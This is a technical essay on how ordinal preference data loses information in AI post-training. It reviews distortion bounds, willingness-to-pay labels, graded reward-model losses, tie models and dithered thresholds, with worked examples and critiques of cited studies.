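Voting theorists have a measure of how much utility a decision can lose by using only order. According to Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced it in 2006 under the name distortion. It is the largest possible value of

total utility of the best option / total utility of the chosen option

across all utilities that fit the voters' rankings. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 3 means that the chosen option might provide only a third of the achievable utility. Researchers usually assume that each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1, which stops a single voter with enormous utilities from dominating the total.

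Suppose one voter prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to X, and a voting rule picks X. In the worst case, the voter who prefers X barely cares and gets a utility of 0.5 from either option, while the other gets 1 from Y and 0 from X. Y's total is then 1.5 and X's is 0.5, so the distortion is 3. Tossing a coin would give an expected total of 1 whatever the utilities, which reduces the distortion to 1.5. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, proved that there is always a worst case of this kind, in which each voter values their top few options equally and the rest at zero.

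### A compromise that never wins

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) applied this idea to AI by treating prompts as voters. In its simplified account, a model learns a fixed set of answering strategies in pretraining, and later training only changes which strategy it uses for which prompts. The strategies are the candidates, ranked for each prompt by the quality of the answers they produce. The problem arises even if all raters agree, whereas *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) analyzes distortion from disagreement between people.

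The simplest case is a model that cannot tell prompts apart and has to use one strategy for all of them. This table adapts an example from Zhao and colleagues.

| | Strategy X | Strategy Y | Strategy Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Z is the best strategy overall, although it is not the best for any single prompt. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF is equivalent to Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. X wins under this rule, and Z's extra utility is lost. A different voting rule would not solve the problem, because if Z had a utility of 0.1 on every prompt, the rankings would be the same but X would be the right choice.

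Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result for models that can partly distinguish prompts. For any pretrained model and any training method that uses only preference order, there is some objective on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The result assumes that prompts far outnumber both the strategies and the ways the model can tell prompts apart.

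To see where the square root comes from, suppose a model has 100 strategies and 1,000 prompts. The prompts form ten groups of 100 that the model cannot tell apart, and each group ranks a different strategy first. The rankings don't show which group has the most at stake, so a cautious training method makes the model use the ten favorites equally often. Suppose each prompt in one group gets a utility of 1 from the group's favorite and almost nothing from the other strategies, while each of the remaining 900 prompts gets about 0.01 from any strategy. The model's expected total is 100 × 0.1 + 900 × 0.01 = 19. Always using the first group's favorite would give 100 + 9 = 109, or 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the ratio is about 51.

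Nobody knows how many strategies a real model has in this sense, so we can't use the theorem to predict how large the loss will be for any particular system. Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, meaning rechecking and revising earlier steps, is a real compromise strategy. It makes answers to easy problems longer but can correct answers to hard ones. They asked Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a rater, to choose between two correct answers to the same question, only one of which included backtracking. With standard labeling instructions, it preferred the direct answer 78% of the time on math problems. On a set of other problems, it preferred the direct answer 52% of the time and the one with backtracking 41%.

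This experiment explains how responses that backtrack could lose many comparisons, but it doesn't show that preference training suppresses backtracking. Every answer was correct, which excluded the cases where backtracking helps most. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train a model on these choices or ask people to make them.

### When noise hides the stakes

Inconsistent choices can reveal strength of preference if the Bradley-Terry formula holds. Zhao and colleagues show that this remedy fails if raters follow a different version of the formula, in which the chance of preferring answer i to answer j is

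uᵢ / (uᵢ + uⱼ),

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the answers' utilities. Raters who follow it choose the better answer 90% of the time whether the utilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.009 and 0.001. Their choices reveal the ratio between two utilities but not whether the prompt is important. The loss can then grow in proportion to the number of strategies rather than its square root. The bound is larger because Zhao and colleagues no longer require the utilities for each prompt to add up to 1.

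Writing u as eʳ turns this into the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, so the two versions fit the same choices equally well. They differ in whether an answer's value is r or eʳ. Each prompt's scores have an arbitrary zero point, which is harmless if the value is r but leaves the prompt's importance unknown if the value is eʳ. Developers therefore have to assume that raters' errors depend on differences in value, not ratios, to trust the gaps that a reward model learns.

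Training can also discard strengths of preference that a reward model has learned. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, generates several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. With two answers per prompt, the better one gets the same normalized score whether it leads by 5 points or 0.1. *GOPO* (2026) questions whether training should use the size of rewards when reward models learn from order, and proposes using ranks instead. Ranks avoid relying on doubtful gaps between rewards, but they contain no information about which prompts matter more.

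### Adding a few questions about size

Zhao and colleagues recommend adding a small amount of cardinal data, such as flags on especially bad answers or ratings of how much better one answer is than another. They rely on a result by Amanatidis and colleagues, who studied voting rules that combine voters' rankings with their answers to a few questions about their utilities.

Amanatidis and colleagues ask how much a voter values their favorite option, then search down the voter's ranking for the last option worth at least a chosen fraction of that value, halving the range with each question. Every option ranked above the one they find is given the same value as it, which is a cautious estimate. Repeating the search with smaller fractions gives a rough value for each option. With enough searches, the distortion stays below a fixed limit no matter how many options there are.

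The number of questions grows as the square of the logarithm of the number of options. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, that is about 44 questions for 100 options and 177 for 10,000. The saving over asking for every value is large only when there are many options. Each voter would have to answer this many questions for every prompt given to an AI system, which would be a very large amount of data across a million prompts.

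However, the answers don't have to be precise. Amanatidis and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold if each stated value is wrong by up to a constant factor, though with a higher limit on distortion. If each voter's utilities add up to 1, yes-or-no questions also work, such as whether one option is at least three times as good as another. According to *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), asking each voter even one question reduces the worst-case distortion of rules that don't use randomness from the order of the square of the number of options to the order of the number itself.

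Zhao and colleagues also suggest telling raters to declare a tie unless one answer is much better. If raters in the table's example ignored differences below 0.2, X and Z would tie on the first two prompts and Z would win the third. This works when only large differences matter, but it discards small improvements that could add up.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal data by asking about willingness to pay, which economists use to measure how much people value something. For each pair of answers, a labeler chose the better one and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Five labelers made more than 25,000 judgments and said that stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing. One labeler valued replacing an error message with a full answer about data structures at 6.34, while an improvement to an already accurate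 answer about the nuclear family received 0.13.

They then changed DPO to use these amounts. If r and r′ are the log probability ratios of the worse and better answers, as defined for KTO, and w is the stated payment, the loss for one pair is

[β(r′ − r) − w]².

Ordinary DPO lowers its loss by widening the gap between any two answers, however little the difference matters. The new loss is lowest when the gap equals the payment, so training makes a larger change where the payment is larger. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward model trained on unlimited, accurate payments would always lead to the preferred model, provided training finds the one with the highest average reward.

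Contrary to their claim, their data do not show that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The payments cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would, which they treat as evidence against the model. But the model's logistic shape describes the noise in judgments of one pair, not how the gaps vary across pairs. They also found that training on payments reduced the squared error in predicting new payments by 56% compared with DPO. This shows that the payments contain a repeatable signal, but the comparison favors the method that trained on payments.

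### Does training on payments help?

The most direct test used real payments and trained only one number, the weight on each model in a mixture of two. The models differed only on three prompts. Labelers judged answers to those prompts and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, the payment method put more weight on the preferred model 90.3% of the time, and DPO did so 83.3% of the time.

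The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The payment method's choice was at least as good as the alternative in 44 of them and DPO's in 16, which implies that the labeler was indifferent in 12. In the other 36, the labeler preferred the payment method's choice 32 times and DPO's four times. This is strong evidence that payments helped when the methods disagreed, but Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which may exaggerate the difference. The same labelers supplied the payments and the final verdicts, so the test measures whether their judgments were consistent.

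In a test with full training, Whitfill and Slocum simulated strengths of preference by using a reward model to compute the exact gap between each pair of answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model either on those gaps or only on which answer was better. The model trained on gaps achieved a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 steps than the other did after more than 14,000. These results show how useful precise strengths could be, but real labelers cannot supply them.

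Whitfill and Slocum then repeated the full training with real payments.

| Measure | DPO | Payment method |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by an AI judge's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
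| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. The payment method was no better at predicting the preferred answer overall, but it did better on important pairs and worse on style. This is weak evidence, though, because Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results. Both methods were barely better than chance at picking the preferred answer, and the style percentages match 6 and 5 out of 9, so the style sample may have been tiny.

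The results also changed a lot with β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The table uses a β of 0.1. At 0.01, the payment method favored the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO did so 50% of the time. At 0.25, each did so only 34% of the time. The payment method was ahead on both weighted measures at all three settings, which is more convincing than the size of any one difference.

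### How common are the bad cases?

The worst cases in these theorems may be rare. Ebadian and colleagues note that real preferences often lack the structure that produces them. They also calculated exact distortions for several voting rules with up to five options, which were much lower than the general bounds suggest. For the related problem of dividing items between people, *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms* (2026) describes some worst-case results as "overly pessimistic". It presents a method that uses only rankings and has an average distortion of about 1.58.

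Average losses can still be large if a few prompts account for most of the value. In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) studied voters with random utilities. If every value in a range is equally likely, the average distortion is at most 2, even for a rule that ignores the rankings and picks at random. But if almost all utilities are 0 and a rare few are 1, the average distortion of every rule that uses only rankings grows in proportion to the number of options.

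Rankings can mislead training because voters who don't care still have to rank the options. Suppose 1,000 prompts act as voters ranking ten strategies, and only one strategy is useful, on one prompt. The rankings from the other 999 prompts are arbitrary, and they outweigh the only one that matters. Caragiannis and Fehrs found that asking each voter about the value of one option is enough to keep the average distortion below a fixed limit in this all-or-nothing case.

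Missing strength of preference matters when important wins and trivial wins go to different models. When two models differ on thousands of prompts, random variation in importance tends to average out, and the model with clearly more wins is usually better. Recording only which answer won is most misleading when the imbalance is systematic, such as when training improves the style of most answers but makes a few medical answers dangerous.

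### What a payment measures

The labelers in Whitfill and Slocum's study did not have to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review that found hypothetical and real payments broadly similar. Exaggerating every payment by the same factor does no harm, because the relative sizes stay the same. The risk is that people exaggerate more for some improvements, such as those that sound responsible, than for others.

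*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how hypothetical payments behave. The researchers asked 530 people in 52 countries to talk to four AI models, rate them from 0 to 100, and bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each. Anyone who bid at least the cost would pay only the cost, so the best strategy was to bid what a subscription was worth to them. The researchers later explained that they could not provide the subscriptions.

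Bids and ratings put the four models in the same order on average, and agreed on a person's favorite 72.3% of the time. But 18.2% of bids were zero, and a zero bid doesn't show whether the model was slightly useful or useless to that person. People who correctly answered more questions about the price they would pay also bid less, by about $0.50 per correct answer, so misunderstanding the rules probably inflated some bids.

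People also value money differently. In the same study, after accounting for the model, the topic and technical errors, differences between participants explained 62% of the remaining variance in bids, compared with 23% for ratings. Part of the difference between participants' bids may come from income, in which case pooling raw bids would give wealthier people more influence.

Whitfill and Slocum address this by dividing each labeler's payments by their standard deviation. But this can also remove real differences in importance. Suppose one labeler judges only medical answers and gives payments with a standard deviation of $10, while another judges only spelling, with a standard deviation of $1. After the adjustment, the spelling corrections would count as much as the medical ones. Assigning prompts to labelers at random would reduce this problem.

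A final assumption is that every extra dollar is worth the same to the labeler. This is reasonable for small amounts but not for large ones. Suppose someone has $1,000 and values money logarithmically, so each dollar matters more as they have less left. They would pay $632 for an improvement worth 1 unit and $999.95 for one worth 10 units. A model with two of the smaller improvements would then seem better, judging by total payments, than a model with the larger one, although the two smaller improvements together are worth only a fifth as much.

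Whitfill and Slocum avoided this problem in some of their judgments by setting the value of one reference improvement at 1 and asking how much the others were worth relative to it.

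## Do graded preference labels train better reward models?

Graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" probably do train better reward models, but the clearest gains come from simulated grades. With grades from real raters, reward models made about a third fewer errors than with ordinary training in one experiment and showed no clear improvement in another.

Developers often collect grades and then discard them. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that Meta asked raters for four grades when it trained Llama 3: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". Meta treated the top two grades as the same in training and discarded all pairs with the other two. *HelpSteer2-Preference* also excluded pairs whose average grade was close to zero, because such preferences might add noise. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025)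 describes training a 72-billion-parameter reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which only takes into account which answer was preferred.

### What a grade could add

Asking whether the winner is "slightly better" or "much better" adds a threshold on each side of the one that a pairwise choice already has at zero. Suppose a rater's impression of the difference varies as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the rater says "much better" whenever the impression exceeds 2 units. For the four answers from the earlier example, the number of comparisons needed to measure a gap with a standard error of 0.25 is then:

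| Pair | Gap | Choice only | Choice with two grades | Unlimited grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and B | 0.5 | 68 | 54 | 48 |
| D and C | 3.5 | 560 | 110 | 48 |
| D and A | 5 | 2,400 | 350 | 48 |

Grades add little information when two answers are close in quality and a lot when they are far apart. Without grades, the estimated gap between D and A depends on how often A wins, which is 0.7% of the time. With grades, it also depends on how often D wins by only a little, which is 4% of the time. This benefit requires every rater to place the "much better" threshold at the same point.

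### Ways to train on grades

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to include grades in the training loss. In this table, s is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Settings, strongest grade first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | −log σ(s) | none |
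| Margin | −log σ(s − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Weighting | −w log σ(s) | w = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft target | −p log σ(s) − (1 − p) log σ(−s) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |
| Ordinal regression | −log [σ(b − s) − σ(a − s)] | thresholds a and b learned from data |

Meta tried the margin method for Llama 2, *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced weighting, and Apple used soft targets. All three methods require developers to choose the numbers by hand. Margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 also assume that the grades are evenly spaced, but on rating scales they often aren't.

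The soft-target loss can also teach a model that a difference is small, which the ordinary, margin and weighted losses cannot. Those three keep falling as s grows, so even a "slightly better" label always pushes the two scores further apart. The soft-target loss is lowest when s = log [p / (1 − p)], which is 2.9 for the strongest grade above and 0.6 for the weakest. If s is already 4, a soft target moves the scores closer together.

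Ordinal regression treats the grade as the output of a quantizer with unknown thresholds. Each grade covers an interval of reward gaps from a to b, and the loss is low when the model gives that interval a high probability. If "slightly better" covers 0.5 to 2, the loss is 1.04 when the model's reward gap s is 1 and 3.31 when s is 5, so training shrinks a gap that is too large for its label. The top grade has no upper limit, so its loss simplifies to −log σ(s − a), a margin loss with a learned margin.

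Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the scores and thresholds can then grow without limit. If every training pair already falls in the right interval, scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss. To prevent this, they add a penalty on the squares of the thresholds.

### Results with real grades

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets in which people graded pairs from −3 to 3. They used three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two public tests, RewardBench and RM-Bench, which check how often a reward model prefers the better answer. The averages over the six combinations of dataset and base model were:

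| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Weighting | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3% | 60.7% |
| Ordinal regression, separate thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| Soft target | 73.8% | 59.9% |

With symmetric thresholds, "much better" covers gaps of the same size whichever answer wins. The all-threshold loss is a variant that adds up a penalty for each threshold, and each penalty grows as s moves further onto the wrong side of that threshold. Ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds had the highest average on both tests, but it came first in only seven of the 12 comparisons and tied for last in one. The other two methods with learned thresholds did no better than the margin method. Learning thresholds is therefore not clearly better than choosing margins or weights by hand.

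Every method in the table uses grades, so these figures don't show whether grades help at all. Afsharrad and colleagues compared ordinal regression with ordinary Bradley-Terry training for one base model and one dataset. On RewardBench, the model trained with ordinal regression made 282 errors, 35% fewer than the 433 made by the model with ordinary training.

That comparison may overstate the advantage of ordinal regression, because a baseline trained for fewer passes through the data might have made fewer errors. Afsharrad and colleagues trained all their models for eight passes, while *Nemotron-Cascade* got its best results from one, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that a third pass reduced an ordinary reward model's accuracy on new pairs.

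Afsharrad and colleagues also found that the average size of an error, measured as the score gap in favor of the wrong answer, fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because doubling every score doubles every error without changing any decision, and the penalty on thresholds pushes the ordinal model toward smaller scores. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by the typical gap between its scores.

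The ordinal model learned something about preference strength. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds to finished reward models that had used margins, weights or soft targets gave an exact accuracy of at most 16.1%. But 29.7% is low for seven possible grades, and the ordinal model's exact accuracy on the validation data was about 55%.

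In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one grade to imitate raters who are too strict or too generous. Even when they shifted every label, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. This is reassuring about inconsistent raters, but it also suggests that exact grades contribute little to the score on RewardBench, which checks only which answer is better.

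### Labels that are right on average

Liu, Pan and colleagues interpret a grade as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer an answer. They turn each label into a number, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same", and use it as the soft target p. They assume only that labels are right on average. If 80% of people prefer an answer, its average label must be 0.8, whether raters choose from two labels or five.

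Suppose the available labels are 0, 0.5 and 1. Raters could produce an average of 0.8 by giving a 0.5 with probability 40% and a 1 with probability 60%, or by giving a 0 with probability 20% and a 1 with probability 80%. In general, if the true share is z and raters use only a label a below it and a label b above it, b must have probability

(z − a) / (b − a).

Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that every set of label probabilities that satisfies their assumption is a mixture of such two-point distributions. For example, mixing the two distributions above equally gives 10% zeros, 20% halves and 70% ones, which also average 0.8.

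The soft-target loss is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the average label. If coarse and fine labels have the same average for each comparison, they have the same expected loss, and unlimited data of either kind would train the same reward model.

Finer labels help with limited data because they vary less. When the true share is 80%, a label's variance is 0.16 with two options, and can be as low as 0.06 with three evenly spaced options and 0.01 with five. Liu, Pan and colleagues also prove that graded labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter limit on overfitting. The theorem does not quantify the difference.

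The researchers needed to know the true shares to test the theory, so they simulated them. A 27-billion-parameter reward model scored both answers in each pair, and the researchers converted the score gap into a probability. They then drew labels from two-point distributions and trained two small language models as reward models, five times for each kind of label. They tested accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

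| Labels | Llama 1B, same dataset | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same dataset | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On the same dataset, the differences are about as small as the variation between training runs, but on RewardBench they are much larger. Adding a single middle label, which let the simulated rater call a tie, brought two-thirds of the possible gain for Llama and three-quarters for Gemma. But the gain depends on the training loss. With hinge loss, which stops pushing scores apart once they differ by a fixed margin, five labels beat two by only 0.8 points on RewardBench.

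The researchers generated labels that satisfied the assumption exactly, so these results show what grades could achieve if raters met it. The simulated rater was also unusually good: a large reward model that ranked first on RewardBench at the time. Finer labels let the small models copy its probabilities more closely, but a person who calls an answer "slightly better" has no such probability to report. Liu, Pan and colleagues compare this copying to knowledge distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's predictions.

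### Does "slightly better" mean 75%?

Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. Without that instruction, we have little reason to expect raters to use the label that way. The people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often reversed their choices three days later, so labels of 0.75 and 1 would both have been too high as probabilities that they would repeat a choice. That doesn't refute the 75% assumption, which concerns averages over many raters.

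Raters also disagree about grades. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a public dataset of graded comparisons, and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement on the grades was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which collected new grades directly, reached 0.49.

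A more basic problem is that the strength of a preference differs from the share of people who hold it. Suppose every rater calls the typo-corrected answer from the earlier example slightly better. The average label is 0.75, but the true share is 100%, so the assumption fails. This failure helps the model learn strength, because a soft target of 0.75 trains it toward a score gap of 1.1, while binary labels would push the scores apart without limit. Raters who followed the suggested instruction would have to give the corrected answer the top grade, and the label would no longer show how much the correction matters.

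### Ties

Most of the improvement in the simulation came from the middle label, yet many developers drop tied pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the two standard ways to include ties in the Bradley-Terry model.

Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 assumes that people cannot perceive differences below some threshold α. If d is the latent quality of answer i minus that of answer j, then

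P(i wins) = σ(d − α), P(j wins) = σ(−d − α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that this is ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds, here with three labels.

Davidson's model of 1970 makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

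P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−d + 2νe^−d/2), P(tie) = 2νe^−d/2 × P(i wins).

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. According to *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019), this model keeps Luce's axiom, the rule behind Bradley-Terry. Under this rule, the ratio of wins to losses between two answers depends only on their qualities, however many ties occur.

The choice of model determines what dropping ties does to the learned gaps. Suppose equal answers tie half the time, which corresponds to α = 1.1 or ν = 1. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would then learn these gaps, depending on whether developers drop ties or make raters pick a winner, which they do at random:

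| True gap | Rao-Kupper, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper, winner forced | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, winner forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 2.54 | 3 | 1.5 |

If Davidson's model is right, dropping ties wastes data but leaves the gaps correct, and forcing a winner halves every gap, which changes only the scale. If Rao and Kupper's is right, both practices distort the gaps' relative sizes. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived how much forced choices shrink a gap under the Rao-Kupper model and proved that the shrinkage never exceeds log [(1 + θ²) / 2θ], where θ = e^α. In the example, that limit is 0.51.

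Liu, Ge and Zhu corrected for the shrinkage when training a model of 2.8 billion parameters with DPO. In comparisons with a clear winner, one AI judge preferred its answers to those of ordinary DPO 56% of the time, and another did so 54% of the time. But the improvement may not come from correcting the shrinkage, because the correction used θ = 5, which implies that equal answers tie two-thirds of the time. When the same two AI systems labeled ties in the training data, they found at most 3,553 in more than 160,000 pairs.

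Liu, Pan and colleagues give a tie the soft target 0.5, which has the same average effect as forcing a random choice. They consider a separate model of ties unnecessary because a reward model does not have to predict ties and the extra parameter needs tuning. In another field, *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) provides some support for simple methods. It found that Davidson's model of ties fitted its data significantly worse than simple rules such as counting a tie as half a win for each side.

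Experiments suggest that dropping ties has little effect on how models rank responses but makes the models overconfident. Liu, Pan and colleagues fixed the number of training pairs and varied the share that were ties. With 25% ties, accuracy on the same dataset rose by about 1 point for both models. On RewardBench, the results for shares of 25% to 75% ranged from 1.2 points worse to 1.7 points better than training without ties. Ties changed the predicted probabilities far more. Gemma's average penalty for wrong probabilities fell from 6.48 without ties to 0.60 with 25% ties. Always predicting 50% would score 0.69.

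Chen, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in translation. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one answer in each marked as the winner, made the results worse. Versions of DPO based on the two tie models avoided this decline and kept the model closer to its starting point. On new tied pairs, a model trained only on clear preferences produced reward gaps between the two answers with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it often assigned almost all the probability to one of two equally good answers. The Rao-Kupper version reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. The ties came from an automatic measure of translation quality, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would call these pairs ties.

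Dropping close pairs can still make sense when their labels are very noisy. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labeled pairs for training a larger one. Training on only the 30% of labels it was most confident about gave 67.7% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for all its labels and 64.4% for the original human labels.

### Strength without asking for it

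Developers can also infer the strength of a preference from information they already have. Kaufmann and colleagues tried ResponseRank with response times, but the method can use any signal that is comparable within a group. It ranks each rater's choices separately and ignores the exact times, because five seconds may be quick for one rater and slow for another.

The reward model then learns to reproduce each ranking. For a fast choice with score gap s₁ and a slower one with gap s₂, the probability of the observed order is

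[e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] × [e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)].

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero that is always ranked last, so the formula also rewards scoring the chosen answer above the other one in each pair. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the probability is 49%. If the gaps are swapped, it is 22%. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so developers can mix pairs that have a strength signal with pairs that don't.

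Unlike response times, agreement between raters helped on real data. MultiPref has four ratings for each pair, and Kaufmann and colleagues treated greater agreement as a stronger preference. This method raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 3 points, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. However, collecting four ratings costs far more than asking one rater for a grade, and agreement has the same weakness as choice frequencies, because raters may all agree about a minor difference such as a typo.

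The raters' own grades, "slightly" or "clearly" better, helped much less. They raised the score by 0.6 points, a statistically insignificant gain (p = 0.414). Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the grades were noisy and that one grade was much more common than the other, which left few pairs to rank against each other. Because the test used only two grades and one dataset, it is weak evidence against grades in general.

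### When the stated gaps are wrong

Grades can also make training worse if developers trust them too much. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, studied this with pairs in which each answer also had a numerical rating. If g is the difference between the two ratings, and r′ and r are the log probability ratios of the better and worse answers, as in DPO, one of their losses is

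−log σ(β(r′ − r) − kg).

This is a margin loss whose margin is the rating gap multiplied by k, which measures how much the developer trusts the ratings. A second version adds the squared difference between β(r′ − r) and g to the ordinary DPO loss, much like the method for willingness-to-pay labels. This version still works if some pairs have no ratings, and it did better than DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

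Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings of how much better one answer is than another can greatly reduce the data needed for training. For known methods that use only choices, the amount of data required for their guarantees grows exponentially with the range of quality, because the worse answer almost never wins when the gap is large. With accurate ratings, it grows only polynomially. In tests on three base models and two benchmarks, the version that used these gaps had the highest win rate against GPT-4 in three of six cases and came second or third in the others. But GPT-4 gave the ratings, so the result may not carry over to ratings from people.

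The researchers then corrupted the ratings by swapping the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in 10% or 30% of pairs. As the number of swaps grew, performance fell quickly with k = 4 but barely changed with k = 1. Their theory guarantees that, however bad the ratings are, some value of k makes the method perform at least as well as DPO is guaranteed to. Finding that value requires knowing how accurate the ratings are or testing several values against a benchmark that developers already trust. Viano and colleagues tried five values on one base model and used the best for the other two.

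## When does added randomness recover lost distinctions?

Added randomness can recover lost distinctions if it moves the threshold before the rater gives a label and developers average enough labels. In the four-answer example, B and C get the same 3 every time because the rater's thresholds never move. If the threshold for a 4 varied, C would pass it more often than B. The variation has to follow a known pattern and cover the right range. Random changes to a label a rater has already given only make it less informative.

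### Noise before rounding

Engineers call this technique dither. It lets an image made only of black dots on white show shades of gray, because the density of dots in each area matches the average shade.

*Picture coding using pseudo-random noise* (Roberts, 1962) applied the idea to digital television. Good picture quality normally required at least six bits, or 64 levels of brightness, for each point, because the eye easily notices small steps between levels. Roberts added random noise to the brightness before rounding it and subtracted the same noise at the receiver. Synchronized number generators produced identical noise at both ends. The noise broke up the steps, so three bits, or eight levels, were enough.

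In the earlier example, 2.6 and 3.4 both round to 3. Suppose we add noise before rounding, equally likely to take any value from −0.5 to 0.5. Then 2.6 becomes 3 in 60% of cases and 2 in the other 40%, which averages 2.6. Similarly, 3.4 becomes 3 in 60% of cases and 4 in the rest, which averages 3.4. Each result is still a whole number, but *The Application of Dither to the Quantization of Speech Signals* explains that this added noise, called dither, makes the rounding error average zero for any given input.

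Schuchman (1964), in *Dither Signals and Their Effect on Quantization Noise*, worked out which kinds of noise make the rounding error independent of the original value. There are infinitely many, and the most useful is noise spread evenly over exactly one step, as in the example. Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy (1992), in their survey *Quantization and Dither*, state the condition in terms of Fourier transforms. It means the noise must be equally likely to fall at any position within a step. With noise from −0.25 to 0.25, which does not meet the condition, 2.9 and 3.1 would still both round to 3 every time.

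Lipshitz and colleagues also compare subtracting the noise afterward with leaving it in. The average can be correct either way, but individual results usually vary more if the noise stays in. For the value 2.6, the variance is 0.24 with the noise left in and 0.083 with it subtracted, so the first method needs about three times as many samples for an equally precise average. Subtraction requires a record of the noise, which for feedback means recording which threshold applied to each label.

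### A random threshold

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has only one threshold, so the threshold has to move across the whole range of quality instead of a single step. Suppose an answer has a quality q between 0 and 1, and the threshold T is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The rater says yes when T is below q. The part of the range below q has length q, so

P(yes) = P(T < q) = q.

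A uniform random threshold makes the labels right on average, so the share of yes labels estimates the hidden quality directly. Liu, Pan and colleagues had to assume that graded labels were right on average.

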